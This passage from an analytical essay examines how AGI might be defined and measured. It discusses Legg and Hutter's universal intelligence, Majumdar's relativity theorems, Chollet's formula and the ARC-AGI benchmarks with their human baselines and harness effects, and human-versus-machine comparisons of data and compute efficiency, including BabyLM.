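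Leike and Hutter show that a finite table of AIXI's actions for the early rounds can score as close to the maximum as one likes, if the table is long enough that later rewards hardly matter. Such a table would have learned nothing, which is Chollet's complaint about measuring skill alone. Legg and Hutter's answer is consistent if AGI concerns only what a system can do. It is less satisfying for comparing a machine with a person under similar conditions, since we can infer little from AIXI's optimal behavior about what a limited machine could achieve.

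Some proposed fixes take running time into account. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also counts how long the program runs. This makes the weights computable, but it penalizes slow environments rather than slow agents. The anytime test comes closer to penalizing slow agents, because one version speeds up the interaction and an agent that thinks for too long falls behind.

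The framework also helps the agent by giving it a reward between 0 and 1 after every action, which nobody receives in the real world. Legg and Hutter concede that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent. They fold this system into the environment for simplicity, and keep it out of the agent because an agent that controlled its own reward could give itself the maximum.

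Having the environment supply the reward is a sensible choice for measuring how well an agent pursues goals. The agent gets no instructions and must discover the goal, but the goal is already precisely defined. A wish for bearable waiting times at a clinic comes with no reward signal, and an agent could have the highest possible universal intelligence without ever having turned such a wish into a precise goal.

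### The Relativity of AGI

Legg and Hutter also answered critics who cited the "no free lunch" theorem. Under this theorem, all algorithms do equally well on average when all possible problems are weighted equally, so one algorithm can be better than another only if some problems count for more. Legg and Hutter replied, correctly, that their weights are not uniform, but this means that the weights determine which agents the measure ranks as more intelligent.

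*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) generalizes this point. It treats AGI as relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a way of scoring performance, and a budget for resources such as compute, memory and time. The agent must meet nine conditions, including breadth, transfer from earlier tasks to new ones, the ability to combine skills, and calibrated confidence. Breadth requires at least a given probability, such as 95%, that the agent reaches a given score on a randomly drawn task.

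His basic theorem is easy to prove. An agent that does well on one task and badly on another will pass if the distribution contains only the first task and fail if it contains only the second. So "this system is AGI" has no definite truth value until someone specifies the distribution.

Majumdar also claims that AGI is fragile because an arbitrarily small change to the distribution can make an agent fail, but his proof does not show this. The proof moves probability onto a task that the agent fails, and it has to move enough to push the agent's total failure rate above what the definition tolerates. If the definition tolerates 5% failures and the agent fails 1% of the time, the shift must be just over 4% to disqualify it. An arbitrarily small shift can disqualify only an agent already at the limit.

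Majumdar claims that no algorithm can certify AGI, even after someone has fixed the tasks, distribution, scoring and budget. He relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns properties that depend on what a program does and not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can read the code of an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it has the property. He argues that AGI is a property of this kind. He concludes that no agent can reliably certify its own generality or that of its successors, so plans for self-improvement that depend on such certificates are ill-posed.

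It is doubtful that Rice's theorem applies to Majumdar's agents. The theorem covers all programs, including those that never stop, and its proof depends on those, but Majumdar's agents have to stay within a budget. If an agent must finish within a fixed number of steps, a tester with enough time could run it on every input it can read in those steps and calculate how often it fails. This is possible in principle, though far too slow for a real system.

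Even if the theorem applies, it only rules out a single procedure that is right about every possible agent, and does not prevent a justified conclusion about a particular one. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop, but anyone can see that a program that counts to ten and then exits will stop.

### Testing one system on a sample

People test AI systems by running them on a sample of tasks and estimating how often they succeed, rather than by deducing the answer from the code. Suppose the definition tolerates a 5% failure rate, and a system passes all 59 tasks drawn at random from the chosen distribution. If its true failure rate were 5% or more, the chance of this result would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The tester can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the system meets the breadth condition. Rice's theorem doesn't affect this calculation,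 which provides statistical evidence rather than a proof.

Majumdar argues in a separate theorem that no rule based on a finite sample can do better than chance across every possible distribution. The proof compares a distribution on which the agent passes with one that gives more than the tolerated probability to a task the agent fails. But a sample is usually enough to tell these apart. If the tolerance is 5% and the second distribution gives 6% to the failed task, the chance of missing that task in 100 draws is 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. A weaker version of his claim is true, because no sample of fixed size can reliably distinguish a failure rate just below 5% from one just above it. Every test with a cutoff has this problem, and testers can deal with it by reporting a margin of error.

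Another of his theorems supports testing on a finite sample of tasks. For a fixed distribution, the expected gap between an agent's average score on n sampled tasks and its average over the whole distribution is at most √(2I/n), where I measures how much information the agent has absorbed from the sample. If the agent has never seen the tasks, I is zero and so is the expected gap. If it has absorbed one nat of information (about 1.4 bits) from 200 tasks, the expected gap is at most 0.1 for scores between 0 and 1. This gives a mathematical reason to keep test questions private.

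Majumdar also calls forecasts of when AGI will arrive category errors, but that criticism applies only to forecasts that don't specify the tasks. Predicting the year in which a system will complete half the projects in the Remote Labor Index, for example, is meaningful.

Random sampling needs a population of tasks to sample from. Mazeika and colleagues used past freelance projects, and still excluded whole categories. No such collection exists for "all cognitive tasks", and two testers who assembled one would probably include different tasks in different proportions. Legg and Hutter's environments include every computable task, and Legg and Veness showed that a tester can sample from them, but only after choosing a programming language. That choice determines which tasks are common and which are rare.

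## Measuring how quickly a system learns something new

Chollet agrees that somebody has to choose the tasks. He rejects Legg and Hutter's absolute scale because he thinks human minds are specialized, much as human bodies are. A fit person can climb a mountain or swim across a lake, but could not survive in most of the universe. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. Chollet would therefore test machines only on tasks that people can learn. He objects that existing tests don't account for how much preparation went into a score.

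### How developers buy skill

Chollet argues that developers can "buy" skill with data, and gives the example of a lookup table that stores situations and good responses to them. In a new situation, the table returns the response stored for the most similar one. It can barely generalize, but it can master any video game if its developers can generate unlimited practice games. More practice improves its play without making it any quicker to learn a different game.

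Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how much skill a system gains on tasks it did not know in advance, relative to the knowledge it started with and the experience it received.

### The formula

Chollet separates the learner from the program it produces by training on a task. The program then responds to new situations from that task on its own. Chollet attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the learner.

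The formula starts from the shortest program that reaches the required skill, and measures information by Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter do. It uses three quantities:

- **Priors (P)** are the share of that program's information that the learner already has before training.
- **Experience (E)** is the relevant information that training offers and the learner does not yet have, added up over every step and divided by the program's length. Noise counts for nothing, and neither does repetition of something the learner has absorbed. But if a slow learner needs to see the same material again, it counts again.
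- **Generalization difficulty (GD)** is the share of the program that is still missing when one combines the learner's starting knowledge with the simplest program that fits the training examples. If that simplest program already handles the new situations, GD is zero.

The intelligence of a system over a scope of tasks is then

I = average over all tasks in the scope of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)].

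θ is the required skill and ω is the value the tester places on reaching it. C is a curriculum, or one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the learner to the required skill, so a learner that succeeds half the time gets credit for only that half.

Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain card game competently is 100 bits long. Two learners start with 20 of those bits, and a set of example games contains the other 80. The simplest program that fits the examples captures only 40 of those 80 bits, so 40 are still missing and GD is 0.4. The fast learner absorbs all 80 bits in one pass through the examples, so its experience is 80 bits, or 0.8. The slow learner absorbs only 20 bits per pass, so it needs four passes, which contain 80, 60, 40 and 20 bits that are new to it. Its experience is therefore 200 bits, or 2.0.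 Both learners end up playing equally well. With ω and θ set to 1, the two learners and a program whose author wrote in the whole solution score as follows.

| System | Skill reached | GD | P | E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Slow learner | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.18 |
| Solution built in | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A test of skill would rank all three equally. The built-in solution scores zero because it leaves nothing to generalize.

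The formula penalizes a system only for the information it uses. Chollet mentions that a tester could also penalize computation, time, energy or risk, but he leaves them out.

Pei Wang, who has worked on AGI since the 1990s, includes such limits in his definition of intelligence, which is the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system in his sense has fixed processing power, must respond in time, and must cope with tasks its designer did not foresee. A program that sorts any list correctly does not qualify, because its designer gave it all the knowledge it needs and it has no time limit. AIXI does not qualify either, since it assumes unlimited computation. Wang and Chollet agree that skill is a product of both intelligence and experience. Wang's definition has no formula for a score, so it is more useful for designing systems than for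 testing them.

### Colored grids

Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, to put his idea into practice. Each puzzle has about three pairs of colored grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker gets a new first grid and has three tries to draw the second one exactly, including its size. In one puzzle, a diagonal line grows until it hits a red obstacle and bounces off.

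The design tries to hold the terms of the formula steady. Every test-taker gets the same few examples, which limits experience. To equalize priors, the puzzles contain no words or arrows and require only "core knowledge", which some developmental psychologists think people are born with, such as an understanding of small numbers, simple geometry and the persistence of objects. Each puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them. He made most of the puzzles by hand, because developers could have reverse-engineered a program that generated them.

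ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 913 teams entered the first contest in 2020, and the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. Language models that answered without reasoning first did poorly regardless of size. Scores rose sharply in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and o3, models that reason at length before answering.

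ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format of ARC-AGI-1 but required more steps, such as applying several rules in sequence. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 on ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that o3 at medium effort scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2, where scores below 5% are mostly noise. The best entry in that year's contest reached 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. By September 2026, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra at 95% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. In December, ARC Prize announced that four contest teams had passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25% with a system that ran offline, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

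ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-2 as fully solvable by humans because at least two people solved each puzzle, which doesn't imply that a typical person can solve them all. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had passed the human baseline with a score of 52.9% and discussed why only two to five of nine people found the intended solution.

### Games without instructions

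In his 2019 paper, Chollet criticized his own puzzles because each answer was scored only as right or wrong. He suggested letting test-takers request feedback until they could solve a task reliably, and scoring them by how much feedback they needed. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, uses a similar approach with 135 small video games.

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nothing on the screen explains what these actions do or what counts as winning. A model is told little more than that it is playing a game and should try to win. The game changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes do not help. The first level is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

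The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". They also wanted every game to be new. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This is as close as the ARC tests come to measuring the program lengths in Chollet's formula. After the first level, a player who pressed keys at random was not supposed to finish a level more than once in 10,000 attempts.

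A grid puzzle comes with examples, but a player of these games has to produce examples by trying things out. The number of actions the player takes is therefore a rough measure of how much experience it needed.

### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* compares a system's actions on each level with a human baseline:

level score = (human baseline actions / system's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

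A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on a level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Reasoning and calculation between moves do not count as actions. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the system completed. The total score is the average of the game scores.

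In this invented example, a system fails the last of five levels.

| Level (weight) | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (capped) |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 40 | Did not finish | 0 |

The game score is (1 × 1.15 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 33%. Without squaring, it would be 44%. Perfect play on the first four levels could earn no more than 10/15, or 67%. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so a completed level scores at least 4%.

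### The human baseline

ARC Prize recruited members of the public in San Francisco and paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. The 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. About ten first-time players tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two finished it.

The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. At launch, ARC Prize used the second-best player's count, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under that rule, one player's lucky early choice could set a baseline that good reasoning could not match. Switching to the median and raising the cap on level scores from 100% to 115% added only about half a percentage point to scores.

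The baseline excludes players who got stuck. ARC Prize's table for the 25 public games lists 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. In one game, only two of 14 people reached the end, so the baseline for its last level comes from the slower of those two. A score of 100% therefore means finishing every game about as efficiently as the typical successful player, which very few people would do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

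A forum user, momom2, called the comparison of "100%" for humans with less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its statistics to get a striking result. The criticism of the 100% figure is fair, because that figure describes the games ARC Prize kept, not the people who played them. But the conclusion at launch didn't depend on it, because the AI scores were also far below 48%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok-4.20 0.10%.

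### What the harness adds

ARC Prize initially ran every model with the same short prompt and no special harness, because it didn't want to measure the ingenuity of the people who build harnesses. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tested those harnesses on other games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that gains on familiar games do not carry over to unfamiliar ones. However, neither game was among the three, so the example seems to show that the harness helped on one unfamiliar game and not on the other.

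Even a minimal testing setup affects the score. In July 2026, OpenAI examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarized old material instead of losing it. On the public games, its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

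ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports results with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The table shows Astra's scores on the 55 games that ARC Prize keeps private but uses to test commercial models.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
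|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even when they won.

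OpenAI reported the 99.9% figure at launch, with a footnote saying that it had used its own harness and that the changes did not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected to this. The headline is only half right, since the same model produced both the 99.9% and the 62.7%. A benchmark score always measures a model together with its harness, so neither score is a property of the model alone.

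The higher figure is the better comparison with people, who remembered their reasoning between moves. A model that loses its reasoning after each action has to rely on its notes. The Provider Adapter also contains no advice about the games, and ChatGPT uses the same two settings. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies under equal conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. Astra's lower score there is evidence that it was not very good at writing down what it would need later.

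With a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra wrote and ran its own programs for individual games, such as a maze solver and a tool for predicting where patrols would move. The human players had no scratch pad or computer, so ARC Prize treats these results as the performance of the model and its tools together.

### Priors that nobody can count

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly, because it uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is incomputable. The ARC tests don't approximate the formula. Chollet acknowledges that ARC-AGI-1 does not measure generalization difficulty. The action score in ARC-AGI-3 corresponds only to the formula's experience term, so two systems that take the same number of actions get the same score even if one started with far more relevant knowledge.

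He also thinks it is generally impractical to measure all of a system's prior knowledge. He therefore proposed comparing only systems with similar priors, and wrote that testers should not use a test on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. Strictly applied, this rule excludes every pretrained language model, including those on ARC Prize's leaderboards.

The best reply is that the formula penalizes only relevant priors. If a game is truly new, a model gains little from having read millions of novels, but a lesson in how such games work could help a lot. The reply depends on how well the designers keep general knowledge from helping. They probably cannot do so completely for people either, since someone who has played many video games expects the first level to teach the controls. Deciding how much of a model's pretraining to count against it is harder, and comparing its reading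 with a human lifetime's experience requires further assumptions.

Action counts also don't measure computation. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses. Wang would presumably care about this difference, but it doesn't affect the score.

### Training for the format

Keeping test puzzles private does not stop developers from training a model on their format. Developers can have a model invent and solve new grid puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train the model on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received a puzzle as plain numbers and correctly referred to 3 as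 green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the color code nor ARC-AGI.

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles after roughly four hours of training and testing on one graphics processor. That is above the human average of 64.2%, but the model has no other abilities. This is close to Chollet's own example of gaining skill from data, yet the model scores high on the test he designed to prevent it. The model scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, so some of its skill did not carry over even to harder puzzles in the same format.

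ARC-AGI-3 is better protected against memorization. It has 25 public games and 110 private ones, and the private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics. ARC Prize never includes public-game scores in its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions.

These defenses cannot stop a developer from training a model on thousands of invented games with the same grid and controls. ARC Prize says it will discount such preparation as far as possible, but it has to detect the preparation first. OpenAI said its settings didn't target the test, but that statement concerns the harness and does not rule out training on similar games. Specialized systems have improved quickly. In 2025, a small network that learned which actions changed the screen won a contest on a preview of the games with a score of 12.58%. In December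 2026, ARC Prize announced that Tufa Labs had won the full ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%.

### What a perfect score shows

Each version of the test has resisted AI for less time than the one before.

| Version | Released | Early best score | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (launch) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |

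ARC Prize expected to keep replacing its tests. It says the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between AI and human-level AGI, which changes as AI improves. This is a reasonable way to find out what AI still can't do, but it makes any single version a poor definition of AGI. If the designers always choose tasks that current systems fail, a low score on a new version mainly reflects that choice and is little evidence of how large the remaining gap is.

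The series also lacks evidence that its scores predict performance on other tasks. In 2019, Chollet speculated that a program with human-level results on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He warned that this might prove completely wrong, as had the psychologist Allen Newell's hope that chess programs would reveal how people think. Models have since passed the average human score on the grids, and in early 2026 the best scored below 1% on the games. The way the harness handled memory may explain part of that failure. Astra then mastered the games but scored only 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index in Anthropic's comparison. These two results are compatible, because a system might learn unfamiliar games quickly and still lack the skills for freelance design work. But they count against treating a high ARC score as a sign that a system can already do most things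 people do.

When it published its human data, ARC Prize wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." In its analysis of Astra, ARC Prize says the model has made meaningful progress towards generalization, but adds "we are not claiming that it is AGI" and points out that it said at launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI. These positions are consistent if passing the test is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. ARC Prize's definition requires a system to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that cannot learn simple games as people do fails that definition, but success shows efficient learning on only a small set of skills.

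Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, also denies that the result proves AGI, though he was impressed that Astra built explicit symbolic models of the games. In one game, it used its own shorthand to record the lengths of the moving parts and the exact sequence of changes it planned. Marcus thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. The games cannot settle that question because their rules are deterministic and their goals are fixed, as ARC Prize acknowledges. ARC Prize is now considering how to test AI systems for open-ended innovation and self-improvement.

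## Learning as well as humans from equal data and compute

ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a player takes in a new game but not what the player learned before it. Under a stricter criterion that also counts this earlier learning, a system is AGI if it becomes at least as good as a human in every domain when given the same data and compute.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks* proposes a milder version, in which the machine gets only the job training that a human would get. The model has still been pretrained on most of the internet. The stricter criterion counts that pretraining as training, just as it counts a person's childhood.

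### Three readings of "ends up at least as good"

Let H(n) and M(n) be the scores that a human and a machine reach in some domain after n hours of experience. The criterion could mean any of the following.

- Equal in the limit: as n grows without bound, M(n) approaches a level at least as high as the one H(n) approaches.
- Equal up to a constant factor: for some number c, M(c × n) is at least H(n) for every n. The machine matches the human if it gets c times as much data.
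- Equal beyond some point: for some number n₀, M(n) is at least H(n) whenever n is n₀ or more.

The list runs from weakest to strictest, as long as more experience never lowers a score. A machine that is equal beyond some point is also equal up to a constant factor, and any machine that is equal up to a constant factor is also equal in the limit.

By one estimate, AlphaStar, the program DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II, needed more than 2,500 times as much practice as people do. Suppose a person's score after n hours of practice is 100 × n / (n + 100), and a machine's is 100 × n / (n + 250,000). These curves are invented, but they roughly match that estimate, with the machine needing 2,500 times as many hours as the person to reach the same score.

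| Hours of practice | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 3.8 |
| 250,000 | 99.96 | 50 |
| 25,000,000 | 99.9996 | 99 |

Both scores approach 100, so the machine equals the person in the limit. It also equals the person up to a constant factor, because it always matches the person's score after 2,500 times as many hours of practice. But after the same amount of practice, its score is always lower, so there is no point beyond which the two are equal.

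The importance of learning efficiency depends on the domain. The machine needs 25 million hours, or about 2,850 years, to reach the score a person reaches in 10,000 hours. In a computer game, 20,000 copies playing at normal speed could complete those hours in less than two months. But a rare disease may have only 300 recorded patients. If a doctor learns to recognize it from three cases and the machine needs 7,500, the machine cannot learn it because too few cases exist.

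A machine's learning curve can also start below a person's and cross it later. A machine that trails a person for the first 5,000 hours and leads after that meets a standard that requires equality only beyond some point, and most employers would be satisfied with it. A machine whose curve crosses at 500,000 hours also meets that standard, but nobody lives long enough to practice for that long, so there is no human data to compare it with.

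### Why the constants need numbers

Some algorithms are optimal in the limit but useless in practice. Universal search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, works on any problem whose solutions a computer can check. It runs all possible programs side by side, giving each a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of program length, and stops when one produces a correct solution. If the best program is L bits long, universal search takes at most about 2ᴸ times as long as that program. This factor doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so universal search is as fast as the best program up to a constant factor.

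For a 1,000-bit program, which would fit on two lines of text, the constant is about 10³⁰¹. If the program took one second to run, the search could take about 10³⁰¹ seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

Marcus Hutter, who defined AIXI, found a way to shrink the factor. His 2002 algorithm for "all well-defined problems" searches for proofs that a program does the required job within a certain time, while running the fastest such program it has found so far. On large enough problems, it takes little more than five times as long as the fastest program it can prove correct. But the search through proofs adds a fixed amount of time, which is again astronomically large.

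Universal search matches the best program up to a constant factor, and Hutter's algorithm very nearly matches it beyond some point, yet neither could do a person's job. Both results concern compute, but the same problem arises with data. All three readings are therefore too weak without numbers, such as "with at most ten times the data" or "from the thousandth hour on". It also matters whether the factor can differ between domains. A machine that needs three times a person's data in chess, 300 times in law and 30,000 times in surgery has a constant factor in each, but no useful one overall.

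No test can refute the claim that a machine learns as well as a person in the limit, or when given some unspecified multiple of the person's data. A tester sees only the beginning of a learning curve, and a system that scores zero for its first million hours might score 100 from then on. A million hours of perfect scores wouldn't prove a claim about the limit either. With an unspecified multiple, if the machine is still behind with 1,000 times a person's data, a defender can propose 10,000. But if the claim is that ten times the data is enough, one clear result can refute it, such as a person who scores 90 after 1,000 hours and a machine that scores 60 after 10,000.

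Flat learning curves sometimes turn upward. The BabyLM challenge is a yearly contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. In one of its tests, models form the past tense of invented verbs such as "veed". *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores on this test did not change for the first 10 to 50 million words of training and then began to rise, so someone who had stopped at 10 million words would have wrongly concluded that the scores would stay flat.

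### What counts as data

Comparing humans and models on equal data requires an estimate of how much data a person gets, which depends on what counts as data. Measured in words, people get very little. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, put the total at about 50 million by the age of five, when children process sentences much as adults do. According to the BabyLM challenge's website (2026), DeepMind's Chinchilla model was trained on 1.4 trillion words, more than 10,000 for every word a 13-year-old has heard. Chinchilla's training data was therefore about 28,000 times the five-year-old's total.

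Counting visual input can reverse the comparison. About a million nerve fibers run from each eye to the brain. If each fiber carries ten bytes a second and a child is awake for twelve hours a day, the eyes deliver about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ bytes by the age of five. Chinchilla's training text, at six bytes a word, comes to about 8 × 10¹² bytes, so the child has received nearly 200 times as much data as the model. Touch, hearing and children's sense of their own movements would add to the total.

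Bytes are a poor unit for comparing a child's data with a model's. Most of what the eye sends is nearly the same as what it sent a moment earlier, while a page of text is the condensed result of somebody's thinking. Children born blind also learn to talk and reason, so people can manage without most of those bytes. But a child who hears "cup" while reaching for a cup learns more from the word than a model does from seeing it in a sentence. Bazin and colleagues make a similar point about television, whose words probably count for less than those of a parent who points at things while talking. Counting only words therefore understates what a child has to learn from, while counting raw bytes vastly overstates it.

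It is harder to decide whether evolution counts as training data. A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, and if all of that counts, people have had far more data than any model. The criterion would then exclude almost nothing, because a developer could train a model on every text ever written without exceeding the human total.

A child inherits from evolution only what the genome can store. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes at most, and only part of that concerns the brain. A model with 100 billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes. If pretraining counts as the machine's version of evolution, this model inherits more than 250 times as many bytes as the child.

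It seems fairest to count what a learner starts with and not the search that produced it. Under this rule, evolution corresponds to the work of the researchers who design a network and its learning procedure, and the machine has to start its "life" with untrained parameters. The rule has a weakness, because a few megabytes of very good design may help a learner more than a library of data. People who believe this will object that humans have an unfair start, and measuring the size of what each learner starts with can't settle that objection.

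A similar but smaller question is how to count repeated text. A model that reads 100 million words ten times has had either 100 million or a billion words of data, depending on whether rereading counts. The organizers of BabyLM at first allowed unlimited rereading, arguing that people also keep learning from their memories. Bazin and colleagues object that the organizers did not justify this idea, which assumes a lot about how children learn grammar.

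### What counts as compute

The usual estimate of a human lifetime's compute starts from Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough. A billion seconds is about 32 years, so a person of that age has used

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations.

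In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. That is at most 100 times the human figure, a small gap compared with the 10,000- to 100,000-fold gap in words.

It may even be zero, because the brain estimate is very uncertain. Carlsmith's main methods gave figures from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 10²² to 10²⁶ over 32 years. Others use 10¹⁸ a second, which would mean the person used at least ten times as much compute as the models. Carlsmith was also estimating how much compute a machine would need to do what the brain does, which may not equal the number of events in the brain that could be counted as operations.

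The words "in every domain" also complicate the comparison. Nobody learns every domain in one lifetime, so the model has to be compared with many people. Suppose there are 1,000 occupations, each of which takes ten years of training and practice after a shared 20 years of childhood and school. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the shared years take 6 × 10²³ operations and the 1,000 careers take about 3 × 10²⁶. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations that matched all 1,000 specialists would have used less compute than they did together, but about 100 times as much as any one of them.

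Either count is defensible. Comparing the model with one person is better for judging how good its learning procedure is, because each is a single mind produced by a single procedure. The crowd is the better comparison for questions about cost. The two counts differ by a factor of several hundred, so a definition that doesn't specify which one it uses is ambiguous by that much.

### BabyLM: training on a child's ration of words

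BabyLM tests the data half of the criterion for one domain, language. Since 2023 its organizers have invited teams to train models on no more than 100 million words or, in a smaller track, 10 million. In 2025 they also capped the total words a model could see, counting repeats, at 100 million in the smaller track and a billion for other models. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that the standard tracks do not limit compute (the number of operations). In the two main text tracks of 2025, however, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between the operations a team used in training and its model's average score.

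The best-known test in the challenge is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of English sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Individual human raters score close to 90% and their combined judgment 96%, though each rater saw only 335 pairs.

The best result that Bazin and colleagues found comes from GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, with 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. It is not a clean case of learning from a child's data. The 2024 rules did not limit rereading, and a third of the model's training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories that a much larger language model wrote. That larger model had itself read far more than any child. (Children also learn from people who know much more than they do, so it is not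 obvious that the teacher's reading should count.)

Newer scores are no higher. On 6 May 2026 the best English result on the leaderboard was 80.75% with about 100 million words, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). The best scores on equivalent tests in Dutch and Chinese were 81.7% and 78.6%. The limit on rereading probably explains some of the difference from 2024, and teams still had months to improve their scores.

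*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the 10-million-word leaderboard as it stood on 8 September. The leading model came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system at Zhejiang University that reviewed the literature, designed the methods and ran the experiments itself. The model's overall score was 42.25. This is an average of nine different measures, including how well the probabilities a model gives to words predict human reading times. The separate results are more informative than the average, which is not a percentage of English mastered. The ten leading entries that Yang and colleagues compare scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP. On a test of everyday physical common sense they scored between 36% and 41%, where guessing gives 37.5%.

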